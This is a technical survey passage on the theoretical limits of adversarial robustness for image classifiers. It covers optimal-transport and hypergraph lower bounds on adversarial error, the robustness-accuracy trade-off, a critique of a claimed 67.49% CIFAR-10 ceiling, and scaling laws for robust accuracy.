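For the introduction's two classes, centred at ±1, the formula becomes Q(1 − ε). At ε = 0.5, this gives 30.9%, which is the Bayes classifier's adversarial error under the observed-label standard and the lowest any classifier could achieve.

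The ordinary Bayes classifier, however, is not always the most robust. With means of ±2 and ε = 3, the Bayes classifier, which has its threshold at zero, fails on 84% of inputs, while a classifier that always predicts the same class fails on 50%. Dohmatob therefore warns against confusing the lowest adversarial error with the adversarial error of the Bayes classifier.

### Features weaker than the budget

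In higher dimensions, the best classifier can depend on the budget even when the attack is weak. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The attacker subtracts a single shift z, within the budget, from every member of the first class and adds it to every member of the second. The best z brings the means as close together as possible, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If α is the length of μ − z in those units for this z, the lowest adversarial error is Q(α), and a linear classifier achieves it.

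If the features are independent with variance 1 and the attacker has an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can reduce the mean of every feature by up to ε at once. A feature whose mean μ_i is larger than ε keeps a mean of μ_i − ε, while one with a smaller mean loses all its information. The best robust classifier weights each feature by its remaining mean.

Suppose one strong feature has a mean of ±1 and 900 weak features each have a mean of ±0.1, with the sign depending on the class. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but a classifier that uses all 900 has an error of only Q(3) = 0.13%. The table shows three classifiers, each the best for one of three budgets, and gives the error of each under all three budgets.

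| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with no attack (weights 1 and 0.1) | 0.08% | 4.2% | 38.8% |
| Best at ε = 0.05 (weights 0.95 and 0.05) | 0.11% | 3.8% | 31.5% |
| Best at ε = 0.1 (strong feature only) | 15.9% | 17.1% | 18.4% |

The first row uses weights equal to the means, so the average score of a member of the first class is 1 + 900 × 0.01 = 10, and the standard deviation of the score is √10, or 3.16. The ordinary error is therefore Q(3.16) = 0.08%. An attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 times the sum of the weights, or 0.1 × 91 = 9.1. The average falls to 0.9 and the error rises to Q(0.28), or about 39%.

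Ignoring the weak features cuts the adversarial error by more than half but raises the ordinary error about two hundredfold. This trade-off appears abruptly as the attacker's budget grows. At half the budget, the most accurate classifier is still nearly as robust as possible, because each weak feature keeps half of its mean. The attacker needs the full budget to reduce the means of all 900 weak features to zero.

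The classifiers in this example are derived from the exact distributions of both classes, so wrong labels and limited data have no effect. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the shape of the noise. If the attacker's budget were measured in L2, the best attack would move each input straight towards the other class's mean, and the same weights would be best for every budget size.

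Other researchers have blamed such trade-offs on classifiers that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, describe a problem constructed by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues in which no linear classifier has both low ordinary error and low adversarial error. Preetum Nakkiran argued that a more complex classifier could have both. A more complex classifier would not help in the example with 901 features. After the attacker's shift, the weak features have the same distribution in both classes, so any classifier that relies on them, linear or not, does worse than one that uses only the strong feature.

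### Threes and sevens

The theorem also applies to a finite set of images if each image counts as equally likely. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest adversarial error as follows:

1. Take 2,000 training images from each of two classes and measure the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other.
2. Give each pair a cost of 0 if the distance is at most 2ε, and 1 otherwise.
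3. Use a standard matching algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost.
4. Divide that cost by 2,000 to get C, and compute (1 − C)/2.

For example, if the best pairing contains 400 conflicts, C is 0.8 and no classifier can have an adversarial error below 10% on these images.

They used classes 3 and 7 in three datasets and compared the result with networks they had trained adversarially and attacked with PGD, using L2 budgets. The table's last column gives the budget beyond which adversarial training no longer converged.

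| Dataset | Classes | Network | Accuracy without attack | Training failed beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digits 3 and 7 | three-layer convolutional | 99.9% | ε = 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | dresses and sneakers | three-layer convolutional | 99.9% | ε = 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | cats and horses | ResNet-18 | 97% | ε = 1.5 |

Even where training converged, the networks had higher adversarial errors than the theorem's minimum. The gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because PGD can miss successful attacks.

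Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training failed because attacks at these budgets put much of the data close to the boundary. Overlap alone is unlikely to explain the failure on CIFAR-10, because they found that forcing the error up to 50% takes a much larger budget there than on MNIST, where training still worked at 3.8. Part of that difference comes from image size, since changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 norm about twice as large on CIFAR-10, but even half of 3.8 is more than 1.5.

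With pixel values between 0 and 1, the lowest possible error on cats and horses under an L∞ budget was zero up to ε = 0.2, more than six times the common budget of 8/255. For the two MNIST-style datasets, it was zero at almost every budget below 0.5. At 0.5 it jumped to 50%, because an attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

These calculations probably underestimate the limit for new images. In a larger sample, each image would have closer neighbours in the other class, so more pairs would conflict. A classifier that reaches the limit on 4,000 known images may also have to memorise them, and might do badly on others. Wrong labels can instead make the estimate too high. If someone labelled a 7 as a 3, that image may conflict with many correctly labelled 7s, and the matching would count one of those conflicts as overlap. This effect should be small in MNIST because so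 few of its labels are wrong.

### The adversarial Bayes classifier

An adversarial Bayes classifier is a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial error. It is harder to find than an ordinary Bayes classifier because the adversarial loss at x depends on the classifier's predictions everywhere within ε of x, so one cannot choose the best prediction at each point separately.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, proved that a classifier with the lowest possible adversarial error exists for any norm if at least one of the two classes has a probability density. This needed proof because a series of classifiers could come ever closer to the lowest error without any of them reaching it. The extended version corrects their original paper, which contained two errors and left out the density condition. They also proved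 that, for either class, one of the best classifiers has no thin slivers in that class's region, so every point of the region belongs to a ball of radius ε that lies entirely inside it.

Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, worked out what these classifiers look like when the input is a single number. Let p_A and p_B be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the class's frequency. If the classifier answers A to the left of a boundary point b and B to the right, the ordinary Bayes rule requires p_A(b) = p_B(b). The robust rule requires

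p_A(b − ε) = p_B(b + ε).

Moving the boundary slightly to the right protects the As near b − ε, which an attacker could only just push across before, and exposes the Bs near b + ε. At the best position, the gain and the loss are equal.

For two Gaussians with the same spread and frequency, the midpoint between the means satisfies both conditions, so the two boundaries coincide. They can differ a lot when the spreads differ. Suppose both classes are centred at zero and equally common, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 2 for B. The ordinary Bayes rule assigns x to A when x is within 1.36 of zero. For ε = 0.5, the robust rule assigns x to A when x is within 2.35 of zero, so the boundary moves by about twice ε.

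| Rule | Error, no attack | Error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes (A within 1.36 of zero) | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| Robust (A within 2.35 of zero) | 38.9% | 45.5% |

Under attack, the Bayes rule is wrong more than half the time. The robust rule still classifies most of the As correctly, since they are crowded together, but it misclassifies many of the Bs near the centre.

A classifier can also reach the lowest adversarial error without narrow intervals. Frank proved that, if both classes have densities, every best robust rule on the number line is equivalent to one whose intervals are all longer than 2ε. An attacker can push any input out of a shorter interval, so the interval protects none of the inputs inside it, and it exposes nearby inputs of the other class to attack. The pocket that an interpolating classifier creates around a wrong label is such an interval. Removing it cannot raise the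 adversarial error and may lower it.

### When several classifiers are equally robust

Classifiers with the same lowest adversarial error can differ in ordinary accuracy. In one of Frank's examples, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability of class B is 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. The ordinary Bayes rule puts the boundary at zero. For any ε up to 1/3, every boundary between −ε and ε gives the lowest adversarial error, 1/4 + 3ε/4. At ε = 0.2, this is 40%. The ordinary error is 25% with the boundary at zero and 30% with it at 0.2, so moving the boundary to 0.2 loses five percentage points of accuracy without reducing the adversarial error.

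Robust rules can differ in ways that don't affect the adversarial error. Suppose A occupies the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 and makes up 10% of inputs, while B occupies the rest of the range from −1 to 1. At ε = 1/8, always answering B is one of the best robust rules. Answering A between −1/8 and 1/8 instead halves the ordinary error to 5%, but the adversarial error stays at 10% because attackers can still push the As in that interval out of it. Frank treats two best robust rules as equivalent if switching between their answers on any part of the region where they disagree leaves the adversarial error unchanged. The best robust rule is "unique up to degeneracy" if all the best ones are equivalent.

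Uniqueness matters because adversarial training minimises a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, instead of the adversarial error. Frank reports a follow-up result that, when the data have a density, minimising a convex loss in adversarial training is guaranteed to minimise the adversarial error if and only if the best robust rule is unique up to degeneracy. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) adds bounds on how quickly the adversarial error falls as the loss falls, and these bounds are informative under the same condition.

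*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that, for suitable attack costs, the optimal attack is unique whenever the classes have densities, even with more than two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) notes that there can still be several optimal classifiers, even with cross-entropy loss, because the adversarial loss does not depend on the classifier's outputs at points more than ε from any data.

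Several Bayes classifiers can have the same ordinary error, for example when p(y|x) is exactly one half over a whole region. Ordinary training leaves the choice between them open, but adversarial training with a small budget can settle it. According to earlier work that Morris and colleagues describe, adversarial training selects one with the smallest perimeter as ε shrinks to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for functions that wide two-layer networks can represent, where adversarial training favours a Bayes classifier that changes slowly where data are common.

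### How far the robust boundary can move

In all of Frank's examples except the Gaussians with different spreads, the robust boundary lies within ε of the Bayes boundary. Morris and colleagues proved that, in any number of dimensions, the robust boundary lies at most a constant times ε from the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. These limits hold within any bounded region if the gap between the two class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

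The difference comes from curvature. Along a curved boundary, an attacker can reach slightly more inputs on one side than on the other, so the robust boundary shifts until a difference in the class densities offsets this imbalance. On a smooth boundary, the imbalance and the shift are both about ε. At a corner, the robust boundary rounds the corner off with a curve whose radius is about equal to its distance D from the corner. The imbalance is then about ε/D and the difference in densities is proportional to D, so the two are equal when D is about √ε.

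An earlier limit by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions. This limit is almost uninformative for images. With ε = 0.01 and the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the factor is 0.998, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for the new limits. The constants still matter, since for smooth boundaries the constant typically grows in proportion to d.

The result therefore does not rule out a severe trade-off like the one with 901 features. There, the Bayes boundary and the robust boundary at ε = 0.1 are both flat, but they meet at an angle of 72 degrees, so they are far apart in most places. A change of 0.1 to every feature has an L2 norm of 3.0, which is almost the distance from a class's mean to the Bayes boundary (3.16).

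Morris and colleagues also proved versions of both limits for classifiers that minimise the adversarial error on a finite training set. For a smooth boundary in d dimensions, the guarantee requires somewhat more than ε^(−2d) examples, ignoring constants. With ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples in two dimensions but 10^20 in ten, so image datasets are too small for the guarantee to apply unless the images vary in only a few independent ways.

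## Bounds for many classes and bounds computed from the Bayes error

With two classes, the lowest possible adversarial error depends only on which pairs of inputs conflict. With three or more, knowing the pairs is not enough, because an attacker may be able to move inputs from several classes to the same point. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 therefore require a more general calculation.

### Three images from three classes

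In a simple example, three equally common images, of a cat, a dog and a fox, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. An attacker can move each image by up to ε in L2. Once ε reaches 0.5, the attacker can move any two images to the midpoint of the side between them. Moving all three to the same point requires an ε of at least 0.577, the distance from each corner to the triangle's centre. For budgets between 0.5 and 0.577, every pair of images conflicts, but no point is reachable from all three.

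In this range, a classifier with a fixed answer at every point can protect only one of the three images, so its error is at least 67%. A classifier that answers at random can lower the error to 50%, provided that the attacker cannot predict the random choice. At any point that two of the images can reach, it gives each of their classes a probability of 1/2, so each image gets the right answer half the time. Once ε reaches 0.577, the classifier has to divide its probability at the centre among three classes, and the lowest possible error rises to 67%.

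Random answers never help with two classes because, by the König–Egerváry theorem, some classifier with fixed answers reaches the limit. The norm also matters. Under an L∞ budget, the region an attacker can reach from an input is a box, and boxes that all overlap in pairs have a point in common, so three inputs that conflict in pairs always share a reachable point.

### The conflict hypergraph

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, turned this reasoning into a method for any finite dataset. They represent the data as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two points. Each example is a point, and a hyperedge joins any set of examples from different classes that an attacker can move to the same place. A single example also counts as a hyperedge.

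Let p_v be the probability of example v, and let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to v's label anywhere within ε of v. The classifier's probabilities at a shared point add up to one, so the values of q_v in a hyperedge can add up to at most one. Any set of values that obeys this rule is achievable. At each point, the classifier gives each class the highest q_v of the examples in that class that can reach the point, then assigns any remaining probability arbitrarily. Therefore

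lowest adversarial error = 1 − max Σ p_v q_v,

where the maximum is over all q_v ≥ 0 that add up to at most one in every hyperedge. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software can solve exactly.

For three images, let p be the probability of the most common one. The lowest error is 1 − max(p, 1/2) if the images conflict only in pairs, and 1 − p if all three share a point. The two errors are equal when p is at least 1/2, because always predicting the most common image's label is then optimal in both cases. Dai and colleagues print the corresponding accuracies as losses, apparently by mistake.

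The dual of this linear program describes the attacker's best strategy. The attacker assigns a weight to each hyperedge so that the weights of the hyperedges containing each example add up to at least that example's probability. The smallest possible total weight equals the best possible accuracy. For three equally common images that conflict in pairs, each pair gets a weight of 1/6, for a total of 1/2. The attacker moves each image to one of its two midpoints at random, so the two classes that share a midpoint are equally likely there.

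With 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, there are about 10^37 possible hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore kept only those with two, three or four examples. Leaving out the larger hyperedges removes constraints, which cannot raise the computed value, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error, but it can be loose. For example, if ten equally common images from different classes share a point, the lowest possible error is 90%, but a calculation using only pairs gives 50%.

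On real images, larger groups made little difference at moderate budgets. With an L2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting groups of four, but including them did not change the bound. In three-class problems, triples mattered only when the lowest error exceeded about 40%. At small budgets, the best classifier gets most examples either completely right or completely wrong. A triple with one example right and two wrong already satisfies its constraint, so adding the constraint has no effect. The constraint matters mainly when the calculation with pairs assigns a probability of about 1/2 to all three examples.

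The table shows the running times for all ten CIFAR-10 classes at ε = 4.

| Calculation | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Lower bound | 3 minutes |
| Pairs and triples | Tighter lower bound | 2.9 hours |
| Groups of up to four | Tighter still | Unfinished after a day |
| Limits for all 45 pairs of classes, combined | Much looser lower bound | 5 minutes |
| Estimate for classifiers with fixed answers | Upper bound on the lowest error | 3 minutes |

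At small budgets, the upper bound nearly met the lower bounds, so using pairs lost little. The upper bound rose steeply from ε = 3 on MNIST and ε = 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and the true limit is less certain at these larger budgets.

### How far networks are from the limit

Dai and colleagues calculated the lowest adversarial error for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, including triples.

| L2 budget | All training images (about 6,000 per class) | 1,000 training images per class | 1,000 test images per class |
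|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| 4 | – | 40.8% | 39.9% |

As expected, the limit rises with the sample size, but a sixfold increase in the sample raised it by at most about three percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, networks performed far worse than the limit. For airplanes, birds and ships, a wide residual network trained with TRADES had an error of about 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at a budget where the limit was close to zero. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested, ε = 1. Dai and colleagues also removed the training examples that even the optimal classifier could not get fully right. At ε = 3, this raised the error on the whole training set from 57% to 64%, whereas Lee and colleagues had improved robustness by removing the images that were hardest for networks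 to learn.

With all ten classes, the limit for the CIFAR-10 training images is zero at an L2 budget of 2. The most common L∞ budget, 8/255, allows changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so the limit is zero there too. If a network fails to fit the training images at that L∞ budget, conflicts between the images are therefore not part of the cause.

Conflicts also differ from ambiguity, because two images conflict when their pixel values are close, which depends on the background and contrast as well as the animal. At ε = 4, the highest pairwise limits in CIFAR-10 were for birds and deer, then birds and frogs, then deer and frogs. Cats and dogs were not among them, although people find many of those pictures hard to tell apart.

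### Transport between many classes

*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) calculates the same limit using multimarginal optimal transport, which matches several distributions at once. The underlying theory also covers continuous distributions. The attacker moves each class's distribution by at most ε. The best classifier then picks the class with the most probability at each point, and its accuracy is the total of these highest probabilities. The attacker therefore tries to make the classes overlap as much as possible.

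A coupling sorts examples into pairs when there are two classes, and into groups with at most one member from each class when there are many. Each group adds its weight to the total the attacker minimizes, however many classes it contains. The attacker therefore wants groups as large as possible, but all members of a group must lie within ε of a common point.

Multimarginal problems are computationally intractable in general, but here a small budget leaves few possible groups. García Trillos and colleagues gave two algorithms, one using linear programming and the other using the Sinkhorn method, which approximates the answer by solving a smoothed version of the problem through repeated rescaling.

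They also bounded the error from ignoring groups of more than L classes. The calculated accuracy limit is too high by at most

Σ (k/L − 1) · w_k,

where the sum is over all group sizes k above L, and w_k is the total weight of groups of size k in the optimal attack. For three equally common images that share a point, w_3 is 1/3. With L = 2 the bound is 1/6, which is exactly the difference between the accuracy of 1/2 calculated from pairs and the true limit of 1/3. If triples carry only 1% of the weight and there are no larger groups, ignoring them changes the limit by at most half a percentage point.

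### The lowest possible cross-entropy

Adversarial training minimises cross-entropy, so a lower bound on the error does not show how far the loss can fall. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) found the lowest possible cross-entropy for two classes. They kept the same constraints on q_v but minimised −Σ p_v ln q_v instead of maximising Σ p_v q_v.

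In the previous section's example of four cats and four dogs on a number line, the cat at 6 conflicts with the dogs at 5 and 7, and the cat at 9 with the dog at 10. A classifier reaches the lowest error, 25%, by giving up completely on these two cats. Under cross-entropy, a probability of zero for a correct label would cost an infinite amount, so the best classifier has to compromise. It gives the cat at 6 a probability of 1/3 and the two dogs near it 2/3 each. The cat at 9 and the dog at 10 get 1/2 each, and the other three animals get 1. The average loss is

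(ln 3 + 2 ln 1.5 + 2 ln 2)/8 ≈ 0.41.

The lowest error is a lower bound on the cross-entropy, because −ln q is at least 1 − q. Here that bound is only 0.25, so the direct calculation is much more informative.

For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the same linear boundary minimises both the error and the cross-entropy, but the attack budget changes how confident the best classifier should be. For the introduction's two classes, the ordinary Bayes classifier has a logit gap of 2x. At ε = 0.5, the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy under attack has a gap of x. This lowers the probability of B at x = 1 from 88% to 73% and leaves the boundary at zero.

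General-purpose software was too slow for image datasets, so Bhagoji and colleagues wrote a specialized algorithm. It starts by giving every example in a class the same probability, based on how common the class is. It then either proves that these probabilities are optimal or splits the examples into two groups and repeats the process on each. The algorithm took tens of seconds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Trained networks came closer to the lowest possible cross-entropy than to the lowest possible error, which suggests that part of the gap in error comes from training on a substitute loss.

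Bhagoji and colleagues also used the optimal probabilities as soft labels. At some attack budgets, this helped networks fit the training data and perform better on new images. Unlike labels from human votes, these can be soft even when the image is clear, because it has neighbours in another class within the attacker's reach.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extended the method in 2025 to any number of classes and a broad range of convex losses. For cross-entropy, the constraints again come from groups of images that share a reachable point. For three equally common images, the lowest possible loss is ln 2, or 0.69, if each pair shares a reachable point but all three do not, and ln 3, or 1.10, if all three share one.

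The extension also covers the losses (1 − q^(1−α))/(1 − α), the same family as the generalised cross-entropy that developers use against label noise. The loss is the error at α = 0 and becomes cross-entropy as α approaches 1. When α is below 1, the best classifier can give some labels a probability of zero, which makes the solution easier to compute. A bound computed for a smaller α is also valid for a larger one, but less tight.

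In a test with 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the limits rose with both ε and α, and including triples made little difference to them at small budgets. At large L∞ budgets, the solver failed to finish for cross-entropy, so a value of α slightly below 1 may be more practical there.

### A limit based on the Bayes error

These calculations treat each training image as a separate point, so they cannot detect overlap that would appear only with more data. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) instead estimated a continuous distribution for each class and concluded that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, so if the bound is correct, at most 4.65 percentage points of improvement remain.

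Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verification method proves that no change within the budget alters the answer. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy because verification can fail for inputs that are robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

Zhang and Sun start from the fact that a robust classifier must give every point near an example the same label as the example. They model this by spreading each example evenly over all points within ε, which blurs the distribution of each class. They prove that blurring cannot lower the Bayes error. The Bayes classifier's accuracy at any point depends on the largest class density there. Blurring replaces each density with its average over the surrounding points, and the largest of these averages is never more than the average of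 the largest densities. On two artificial datasets in the plane, blurring with ε = 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.5% to 9.2% on one and from 5.4% to 9.7% on the other.

This theorem gives a valid lower bound because moving an input to a random point in its neighbourhood is one possible attack, so the adversarial error is at least the Bayes error of the blurred data. But the bound can be very weak, because a real attacker picks the worst point, not a random one. For the introduction's two Gaussian classes, blurring with ε = 0.5 raises the Bayes error from 15.9% to 16.8%, while the lowest possible adversarial error is 30.9%.

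Zhang and Sun also give a stricter limit, which counts an input as a failure if its label is at all uncertain or if any input within ε has an uncertain label. With Gaussian classes, every input has some uncertainty, so this limit puts robust accuracy at zero even without an attacker, although the Bayes classifier is right 84.1% of the time. When they tested a network against this standard on one of the artificial datasets, its certified accuracy fell from 84.24% to almost zero. They acknowledge that accuracy under the usual measure, which compares predictions only with the original input's label, can exceed the strict limit.

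### Where the 67.49% comes from

For the usual measure, Zhang and Sun use a different formula, which produces the CIFAR-10 figure:

1. Blur the data by spreading each example over its neighbourhood.
2. Give each point its most probable class in the blurred data.
3. Count as lost all the blurred data within ε of a point with a different class.
4. In the remaining region, add the probability of the less likely classes.

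This applies the budget twice, once in the blurring and again in step 3. Suppose every member of class A is at 0, every member of class B is at 2.2, and ε = 1. A threshold at 1.1 classifies both correctly under any attack, so the lowest adversarial error is zero. But blurring spreads A from −1 to 1 and B from 1.2 to 3.2. Step 3 then counts everything from 0.2 to 2 as lost, which is 40% of each class. The formula therefore caps accuracy under attack at 60%, although the threshold at 1.1 achieves 100%.

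The overstatement is much smaller for the two Gaussian classes, where the formula gives a minimum error of 31.6% instead of 30.9%. But the Bayes classifier still does better than the formula allows, so the formula is not a valid limit for every classifier, and the 67.49% figure is unproven.

The density estimates are another weakness. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each training image and adds up the bumps. The 5,000 images per class are so sparse in 3,072 dimensions that the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the bumps' width.

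The 67.49% figure applies to an L∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the common 8/255. A change of 2/255 to every value has an L2 norm of 0.43. Dai and colleagues found that the nearest CIFAR-10 image from another class is, on average, between 8.2 and 10.9 away, depending on the class. The training images do not conflict at this budget, so the estimated loss of 32.5% of inputs must come from the bumps and the double use of the budget. More data would reveal some closer pairs, but there is no evidence in the known images of overlap on that scale.

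Results under attack also make the 67.49% limit at 2/255 implausible. The most robust networks now classify more than 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, and an input that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. For the limit to hold, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples within 2/255 on at least 2.5% of the test images, even though it was allowed changes four times as large. This does not disprove the limit, because accuracy under attack can overstate robustness. A certified accuracy above 67.49% at 2/255 would disprove it.

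Zhang and Sun support their limit mainly by showing that certified accuracy stayed below it on all four datasets they tested, by 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points. But certified accuracy would also stay below any other sufficiently high limit. Weak training or verification methods could also explain why certified accuracy is low.

### Tolerating a few adversarial examples

Probabilistic robustness is a less demanding standard that allows some adversarial examples near each input. The model must classify the input correctly and may give a different prediction for at most a share κ of the points in the neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun (2024) applied their Bayes-error approach to this standard in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, usually with κ = 10%.

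They argue that the best classifier gives each input the most common prediction in its neighbourhood. To test this, they replaced each existing network's prediction with its most common prediction over 100 random points around the input. This improved probabilistic robust accuracy in all 12 combinations of dataset and training method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it rose from 76.1% to 81.4% for a network trained with random changes to its inputs, but only from 90.6% to 90.8% for one trained specifically for probabilistic robustness.

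Their estimated limit for probabilistic robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than 27 percentage points higher than their limit for full robustness, and the best network came within 0.2 points of it. The calculation uses the same kind of formula as before, but with a much smaller neighbourhood. Zhang and Sun show that if the optimal classifier is probabilistically robust at an input under an L∞ budget, it is also fully robust there within a radius of

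ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/d)),

where d is the number of dimensions. With κ = 10%, this radius is 0.55ε in two dimensions but only about ε/1,900 for CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, that is about a thousandth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, so the guarantee gives almost no protection against a deliberate attack.

The limit is therefore higher because the standard is easier to meet. A classifier that fits a wrong label in a tiny region can meet this standard at every nearby input, even though an attacker can move each of those inputs into that region.

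## Whether classes in real image datasets overlap

Overlap makes classifier errors unavoidable only where an attacker can move images of different classes to the same point. Images in common benchmarks are too far apart for this to happen at the perturbation sizes usually tested. Yet people cannot recognise some attacked CIFAR-10 images, and robust accuracy seems to be levelling off well below 100%.

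### Distances between images of different classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets. They compared the training images with one another, then the test images with the training images. Two images with different labels conflict at a perturbation budget of ε if they are at most 2ε apart. The last column of the table gives the smallest ε at which two training images conflict, which is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels.

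| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest training images | Closest test and training images | First conflict at ε = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The smallest distance is three to seven times the usual budget in the first three datasets. In Restricted ImageNet it is 36 times the budget, mostly because that budget is so small.

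These figures exclude a few images. Yang and colleagues dropped three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples because one image appears twice with different labels and another is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. When an image appears twice with different labels, any classifier must get one copy wrong, whatever the perturbation budget, but the duplicate is more likely a labelling mistake than a sign that the classes overlap.

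If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right under any attack smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class whose region is nearest. If an attacker moves a cat image by less than r, the image is still less than r from the cat region. It started at least 2r from every other region, so it is still more than r from each of them, and the classifier still labels it "cat". The classifier's scores (the distances divided by r) change by at most 1/r per unit of movement, so it does not need to be steep.

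Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these datasets, and that training methods cause the conflict seen in practice. In their experiments, the most robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without an attack. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of these methods.

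### Why distances in a sample are not enough

The proof assumes that the whole region each class occupies is known, not just some images from it. A learner that has only the training images can use the nearest-neighbour rule instead. The table shows that no CIFAR-10 test image is within 0.22 of a training image from another class, but the nearest training image could still be from the wrong class. Nearest-neighbour rules based on pixel distance classify CIFAR-10 badly, even without an attacker.

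Wide spacing in a sample is also weak evidence that the underlying distributions are separate, because random points in many dimensions are nearly always far apart. Suppose two classes have exactly the same distribution, uniform over all possible lists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They overlap completely, and no classifier can beat a coin flip. Two random points differ by at most t in one coordinate with probability 1 − (1 − t)², so they differ by at most t in all of them with probability

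(1 − (1 − t)²)^3,072.

A sample with 25,000 points from each class contains 625 million pairs from different classes. The closest of these pairs would typically be about 0.92 apart, or 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. By the table's measure, these identical classes would look better separated than any of the real ones.

The argument fails even though photographs vary in far fewer ways than random pixels. With only ten independent coordinates, the closest pair would still be about 0.07 apart, just over 2ε at the usual perturbation budget, so the sample would contain no conflicts even though the classes were identical.

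Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish whether the underlying distributions overlap. They argue that close images from different classes must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and that high robust accuracy on those test sets should therefore be possible. It is possible in the sense that some function classifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, but a learner has to find that function without seeing the test labels. In the example with identical classes, such a function also exists for any given test set, but a learner could find it only by luck.

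The transport bounds, which are zero for CIFAR-10 at common perturbation budgets, have the same weakness when computed from a sample. Results also depend on how researchers measure a dataset's separation, and Xiong and colleagues found that there is no standard method.

### Scaling laws that level off near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how robust a network could become with unlimited resources. They adversarially trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The images came from seven generators of different quality, as measured by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is zero for a perfect generator.

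They then fitted formulas for the loss under a budget of 8/255. For a network with N parameters, trained on D images from a perfect generator, one of these is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the constant 0.48 does not. To convert losses to accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%, which is the ceiling near 90%.

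Progress towards this ceiling is slow. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters and halving the second takes 20 times as many images, so halving both takes roughly 370 times as much computation. The team's best network used over 10^21 operations and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time.

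The formula fits existing networks quite well. With a correction for the quality of the best generator, it gives about 74% for the record network. With that generator, however, the ceiling is only about 84%, so the 90% figure assumes better synthetic data than is currently available.

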